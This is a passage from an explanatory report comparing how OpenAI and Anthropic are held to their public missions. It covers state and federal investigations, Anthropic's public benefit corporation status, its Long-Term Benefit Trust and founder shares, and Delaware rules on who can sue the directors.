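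### Other states and federal regulators

Most other officials investigating OpenAI have also relied on ordinary consumer law. In June 2026, days after OpenAI revealed its plan to go public, news broke that 42 state attorneys general were jointly investigating the company. New York served a subpoena for records on advertising, user data, health information and the treatment of children and older people, Stan reported. The investigation concerns ChatGPT users, not the Foundation's assets or purpose. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and said it already had measures to protect its customers, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

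Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June, in what its attorney general called the first lawsuit by a state against the company. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that the state was suing five OpenAI entities and Altman personally over the safety of ChatGPT. Like California five months later, Florida alleged deceptive practices and public nuisance. It also alleged negligence, among other claims, and asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

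After the Hugging Face attack, 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman on 3 August. They told OpenAI to stop one type of hacking test until it showed it could run such tests "in a controlled and responsible way", according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents.

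Many officials can enforce consumer law against OpenAI because each state can protect its own residents, and OpenAI has users in every state. But Iowa's attorney general could not easily sue over the Foundation's purpose, since the Foundation is a Delaware corporation based in California. Dozens of other officials could still pursue a misleading safety claim that Bonta and Jennings both ignored, but if the two ignored a breach of the Foundation's mission, its own directors might be the only people left who could sue.

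Having many enforcers can also produce conflicting demands. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to ensure that no employee suffered for protected whistleblowing. In a later subpoena, Alabama copied several requests almost word for word from their letter, but also demanded the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. Those people may be the best witnesses any of the states could find, but employees may be slower to report the next escape if they expect their names to end up in a government file.

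## Anthropic: a public mission without a charity

California chose to sue OpenAI under business law. It would have little choice but to do the same if it sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because Anthropic has never been a charity. People who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company. A trust with no financial stake in the company chooses most of its directors, and it has no nonprofit parent. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

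### The purpose clause

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC, gives the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. In the 2021 certificate of incorporation, the stated benefit was developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to copies that a researcher obtained from Delaware (Willison, 2026). Anthropic could make this change without answering to an attorney general. In 2020, OpenAI's directors also rewrote their nonprofit's purpose without an outside vote, but California can still sue over that change.

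Both companies' clauses combine an activity with a very broad aim, so a judge would struggle to apply either. But a charity must use everything it owns for its purpose, while a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated benefit. Anthropic's directors could therefore give profit great weight and still comply with the law.

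### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic did not think PBC status was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the status lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to the public, since only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. In 2023 the company therefore created a new kind of stockholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors.

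Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who designed the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. One of the first five trustees was Paul Christiano, who in 2026 became the second director to sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

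The trust could at first elect one of five directors, and its share grew over time to a majority. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, of which the trust was entitled to fill four, common shareholders two and preferred investors one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the certificate then in force. But one of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, holding the deciding vote in a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the others for more than four months, though the trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

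The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to the securities filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but the trust seems to have this power only through the directors it chooses. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade those directors or replace them, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself.

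The trustees have a right to advance notice of some major steps, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Under an older certificate, they had five calendar days to react to a transfer of half the voting power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, favors a threshold of 2% instead. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for information and staff help. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense, whereas at OpenAI the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable.

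### How stockholders can change the arrangement

Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a major change to the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the company's directors agree to it, which was possible only until the trust could elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders votes for it, without the trustees' consent.

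Anthropic calls this supermajority override a "failsafe", because nobody had tried such a trust before and its designers might have made mistakes. The supermajority required was to rise as the trust gained power. But loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* had already argued that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from that agreement.

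The 2026 share sale added another controlling group, Anthropic's seven co-founders. Through a company of their own, they hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose. That percentage stays the same however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues, whereas each new issue of OpenAI shares can shrink the Foundation's 26%. If most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes generally follow those of the public shareholders. Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

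Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, an outside investor who wants more profit could not easily dismantle the trust. The executives and staff whose work it is supposed to check would be best placed to do so.

Delaware's PBC statute does little to stop a company from giving up PBC status. It requires no special vote, so the ordinary rule for amending a certificate of incorporation applies. The board proposes the change, and the holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the certificate requires a larger vote. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general votes, so the main obstacle would be the trust's directors, who could refuse to propose the change.

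A charity cannot become a PBC as easily. Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC. For Helen Marsh's library to become part of a bookshop, its directors would have to sell or exchange its assets instead, and an attorney general could examine the price.

### Who can sue over the balance

Under section 365, a PBC's directors must balance the three interests, but they owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A hospital that feared an attack by Anthropic's AI agents could not sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Only stockholders can, and under section 367 they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%.

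This exception makes an enormous difference to a company of Anthropic's size. In May 2026 private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Stockholders who wanted to sue then needed shares worth about $19.3 billion. Once Anthropic was listed, they needed only $2 million:

shares needed = $2,000,000 ÷ share price

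At the offer price of $83, the threshold was 24,097 shares. It fell to 17,938 when the shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and was about 20,600 at the first day's closing price of just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Four hundred people holding $5,000 of shares each could reach the threshold together, or a campaign group could buy enough shares to sue. However, plaintiffs who sue on a company's behalf must usually have owned shares when the alleged wrong took place.

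OpenAI is still private, so the 2% rule applies to it. At its reported valuation of $852 billion, shareholders would need to hold about $17 billion in shares to bring such a case. If OpenAI goes public, the threshold will fall to $2 million, the same as Anthropic's.

Suing the directors is much easier than winning. A director meets the duty by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person "of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve of it. Suppose Anthropic's directors read a test report that shows a small but real risk of disaster, discuss it for a day, and release the model. A court would almost certainly uphold their decision, even if each of them owned $50 million in shares, because under the statute owning shares does not by itself create a conflict of interest. They would be more likely to lose if they had never opened the report. Even then, the statute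 would usually let the company's certificate protect them from paying damages.

A stockholder could also use the same section to complain that the directors had given up too much profit for safety. The test is just as lenient toward directors in that case, and protecting them from such complaints may be what PBC status does best. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered so much money that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. A PBC's directors could have taken those doubts into account.

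Stockholders will depend heavily on the company for information to judge the directors' record. At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement with its objectives, facts about its progress and an assessment of its success. But the board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The statute doesn't require the company to publish the statement, although a company with many thousands of stockholders could hardly keep it secret. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed with California to publish a report every year.

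### Who can enforce the trust

If Marsh had left $200,000 in her will to keep her model railway running, the gift would not have created an ordinary private trust, because no person would benefit. A railway in a locked attic would not be a charity either. Courts traditionally refused to uphold most trusts like this because nobody could enforce them. Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019) allows a trust for any purpose that is possible to achieve, and a person named in the trust's terms may enforce it. If no such person is willing and able to act, the Court of Chancery appoints one. The current version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, uses the word "enforcer" for this person.

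Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust of this kind. Its terms name as enforcers Anthropic itself and groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. This is a strange choice for a body meant to protect the public, because these enforcers would have every reason to sue if the trustees interfered too much in the business, but little to complain about if the trustees did nothing for years, even if the public suffered.

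Delaware's attorney general has no obvious role. She might argue that a trust for the benefit of humanity is a charitable trust and so falls under her common-law powers. That argument would be hard to win, because the trustees must also consider stockholders' financial interests, and a charitable trust may not serve private owners. The Court of Chancery has some power to modify or end a purpose trust, much as it can redirect a charity's property, but under the Delaware Code (2023) the trust's terms can override that power.

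Anthropic is still subject to the laws that apply to every business. If it misled the public about how it tests its models, California could bring the same kind of claim it brought against OpenAI. But the state could not ask a judge to remove Anthropic's directors for betraying the company's mission.

### The two designs side by side

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks for the public? | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, and probably any Foundation director willing to sue | The trustees, through the directors they choose |
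| Does the law lock assets to the purpose? | Yes for the Foundation's assets, including its 26% stake, but not for the company's | No |
| What does it take to change the company's mission? | The Foundation's written consent, after 21 days' notice to California | An amendment to the certificate, which the board and the stockholders must approve |
| Who can stop a release? | The Foundation's safety committee, or the company's own board | The company's own board |

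Anthropic has promised at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News. Inquisitr reported that the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, 5% would be worth roughly $75 billion, a little under half the value of the OpenAI Foundation's holding at the end of 2025. Charity law would protect whatever reached a charity, but it would give that charity no say over how Anthropic develops AI.

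### Independence without an outside enforcer

Anthropic's design avoids some of OpenAI's worst problems. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee their own decisions. Anthropic's trustees own no shares that would lose value if a delay cost the company billions. Anthropic's investors knowingly bought shares in a for-profit company, and no donor can accuse it of using tax-deductible gifts to build a business. Because Anthropic had no conversion, disputes like those over the value of what OpenAI's nonprofit gave up in 2019 and 2025 could not have arisen there.

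That defence is fair to Anthropic's investors and founders, who misled no donors. It is less comforting for the public, because Anthropic avoided a fight over charitable assets by never giving the public a legal claim to any. In 2025, two attorneys general had the power to make OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control, but no official would have similar power to stop Anthropic's stockholders if they voted to weaken the trust by the agreed procedure.

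Critics also doubt that the trust will put safety first. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that Anthropic's filing plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. The trust's choices of director, which include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, give him some support. Both have run large companies, and Narasimhan has worked in a heavily regulated industry, but neither is a specialist in AI safety. Anthropic could reply that directors need the judgment to listen to specialists and the confidence to overrule a chief executive, and that people with successful careers elsewhere are more likely to have both.

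Nobody knows whether they would use it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who can say no when profit and the mission conflict, and compared Anthropic with OpenAI in November 2023, when staff support helped Sam Altman return. Anthropic's trust could face the same pressure if its directors dismissed Dario Amodei. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave, but on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's employees could join the founders and vote to overrule the trust.
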